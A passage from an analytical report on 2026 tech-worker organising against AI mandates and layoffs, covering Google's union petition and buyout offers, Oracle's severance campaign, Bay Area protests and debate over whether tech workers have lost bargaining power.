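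But Google had its own reasons to offer the packages. Buyouts can reduce payroll with less damage to morale and less risk of lawsuits than dismissals. *Google voluntary buyout offers reach Canadian employees* (Wilson, 2026) reported in November that the offers had spread to five countries as Alphabet tried to control AI-driven costs. The AWU organises in at most two of those countries, the United States and Canada, so cost control explains the spread more easily than the union's campaign does.

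Google also kept its freedom to make compulsory layoffs without first seeking volunteers, which the petitioners had asked it to give up. TechSpot noted that Google Cloud quietly laid people off in May 2026. The union may have made Google more willing to use exit packages, but the public evidence fits ordinary cost cutting at least as well. The union's case would be much stronger if a message showed that executives discussed the petition before approving an offer.

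An exit package lets an employee who is tired of being told to use AI leave with pay. It doesn't help colleagues who stay, and in a poor job market an engineer may not find a better job.

### Oracle's former employees and What We Will

Laid-off workers at Oracle had less success. After the spring layoffs, hundreds from different countries joined a Slack channel with the help of Kaitlin Cort, founder of What We Will, a new organising group for tech workers affected by AI. Together they drafted the April letter about their severance, which they thought was below the industry standard. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, without result.

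One organiser told Bansal that requests went through a ticketing portal, where an anonymous human resources representative answered without explanation. "You don't know who you're talking to that can actually make a decision," he said. Oracle had no recognised union to negotiate with, so it could treat a collective request as hundreds of private ones. The workers had also organised after losing their jobs, when they could no longer threaten to stop working.

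What We Will tries to help people start organising earlier. Cort speaks to several workers a day. Some have not yet persuaded any colleagues, while others have quietly talked to ten or more. She is also writing guidance for tech workers, because existing union materials rarely fit their situation. She said most people who now approach the group want to form a union, which was not true before. Her account is first-hand, but people who contact an organising group are already more interested in unions than most of their colleagues.

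### Organising in the autumn

After the July protests, dozens of workers launched the People's Tech Coalition outside San José City Hall on 1 September to seek more say over workplace technology. Senate Bill 947 was one of its first causes. Its supporters included security guards and supermarket staff, who complained about tracking apps and self-checkout machines. On 15 September, people protested outside Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco against AI taking over jobs and against the company's work with immigration agencies. On 14 November, marchers in the city demanded that companies stop automating labour. That demand went much further than the AWU's petition, under which Google could automate as much as it liked if it treated laid-off workers better.

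Attempts to form unions are harder to follow because organisers usually keep them secret for fear of dismissal. Lansing relays a San Francisco Examiner report in which a member of the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist network, described early efforts at several of the city's major tech companies. The member used a pseudonym and did not name the companies. Such campaigns may end in a recognised union or collapse after a few meetings, so the report is weak evidence of how far the organising has got.

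AI mandates are not the only reason tech workers organise. In October, KQED profiled Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and a core organiser of the Tech Workers Coalition, who became active because of the use of Google's technology in the war in Gaza. At Google DeepMind in Britain, employees voted in May to unionise in order to oppose military uses of AI. People with these concerns may also support a campaign about AI mandates, but we cannot tell from their numbers how many workers object to the mandates.

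### Have tech workers lost their bargaining power?

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have tried to unionise tech companies and written a book about it, believe tech workers lost much of their power after 2022. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan recalls that engineers used to be so scarce that anyone unhappy could leave for another job, so employers offered perks and let them work largely as they chose. When interest rates rose, companies became less willing to spend money on keeping staff. Tan also thinks some executives used layoffs to weaken employees' activism. The change in the job market is easy to confirm, but the executives' motives are harder to prove.

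If Tan is right, AI mandates result partly from this loss. An employer has to let its engineers choose their tools if it fears losing them, but not if it has hundreds of applicants for every vacancy.

A different view is that insecurity is making tech workers organise. Dan Freedman, the Google engineer, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. The AWU's petition also grew fastest during the layoffs of 2026. The two views are compatible, since people who can no longer protect themselves by threatening to leave have more reason to organise. But insecurity also makes them afraid to try. Redwine says organising fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, although large layoffs had been going on since 2022, and that the recent revival has mostly been about AI.

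Layoffs alone were not enough to make workers organize. A Meta employee in London, who was recruiting colleagues for the British union United Tech and Allied Workers, told Bansal that colleagues had accepted some risk of being laid off in return for high pay, but changed their minds when Meta added "invasive monitoring" and had them help train its models. By June the recruiter had hundreds of sign-ups and hoped for thousands. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that tech workers will put up with insecurity for a good salary as long as they keep some control over their work, which an AI mandate reduces.

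Workers can organise and still have little bargaining power. An employer can easily ignore a petition, and even a strike may not do much harm. Jacobin describes how the New York Times Tech Guild held a well-organised strike on Election Day that failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations. Unlike a factory, a website can run for days after its engineers walk out, and coding agents may help managers keep it going for longer. Tan and Redwine therefore advise workers to begin by confronting managers over specific grievances to find out where they have leverage. This can be risky, and Lansing notes that Redwine herself lost her job after trying to unionise.

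Smith (2026) argues in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that organisers should look beyond labour law and issues inside individual workplaces. Events in 2026 partly support this, because unions won more from the California legislature than tech employees won from their employers. But the legislature did not restrict employers from requiring AI use, and the details of how an engineer does her job are easier to settle in a contract than in a statute.

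Meta's employees came closest to changing an employer's AI policy through protest. After they petitioned against the company's recording software, Meta let them pause it briefly, but it suspended the programme only after the data leak. Duolingo decided to stop evaluating AI use in reviews after employees asked questions, with no reported union campaign. The AWU has chosen to deal with job security first. Freedman said that once Google's workers had a solid understanding with the company about their jobs, "then we can start making more powerful demands".
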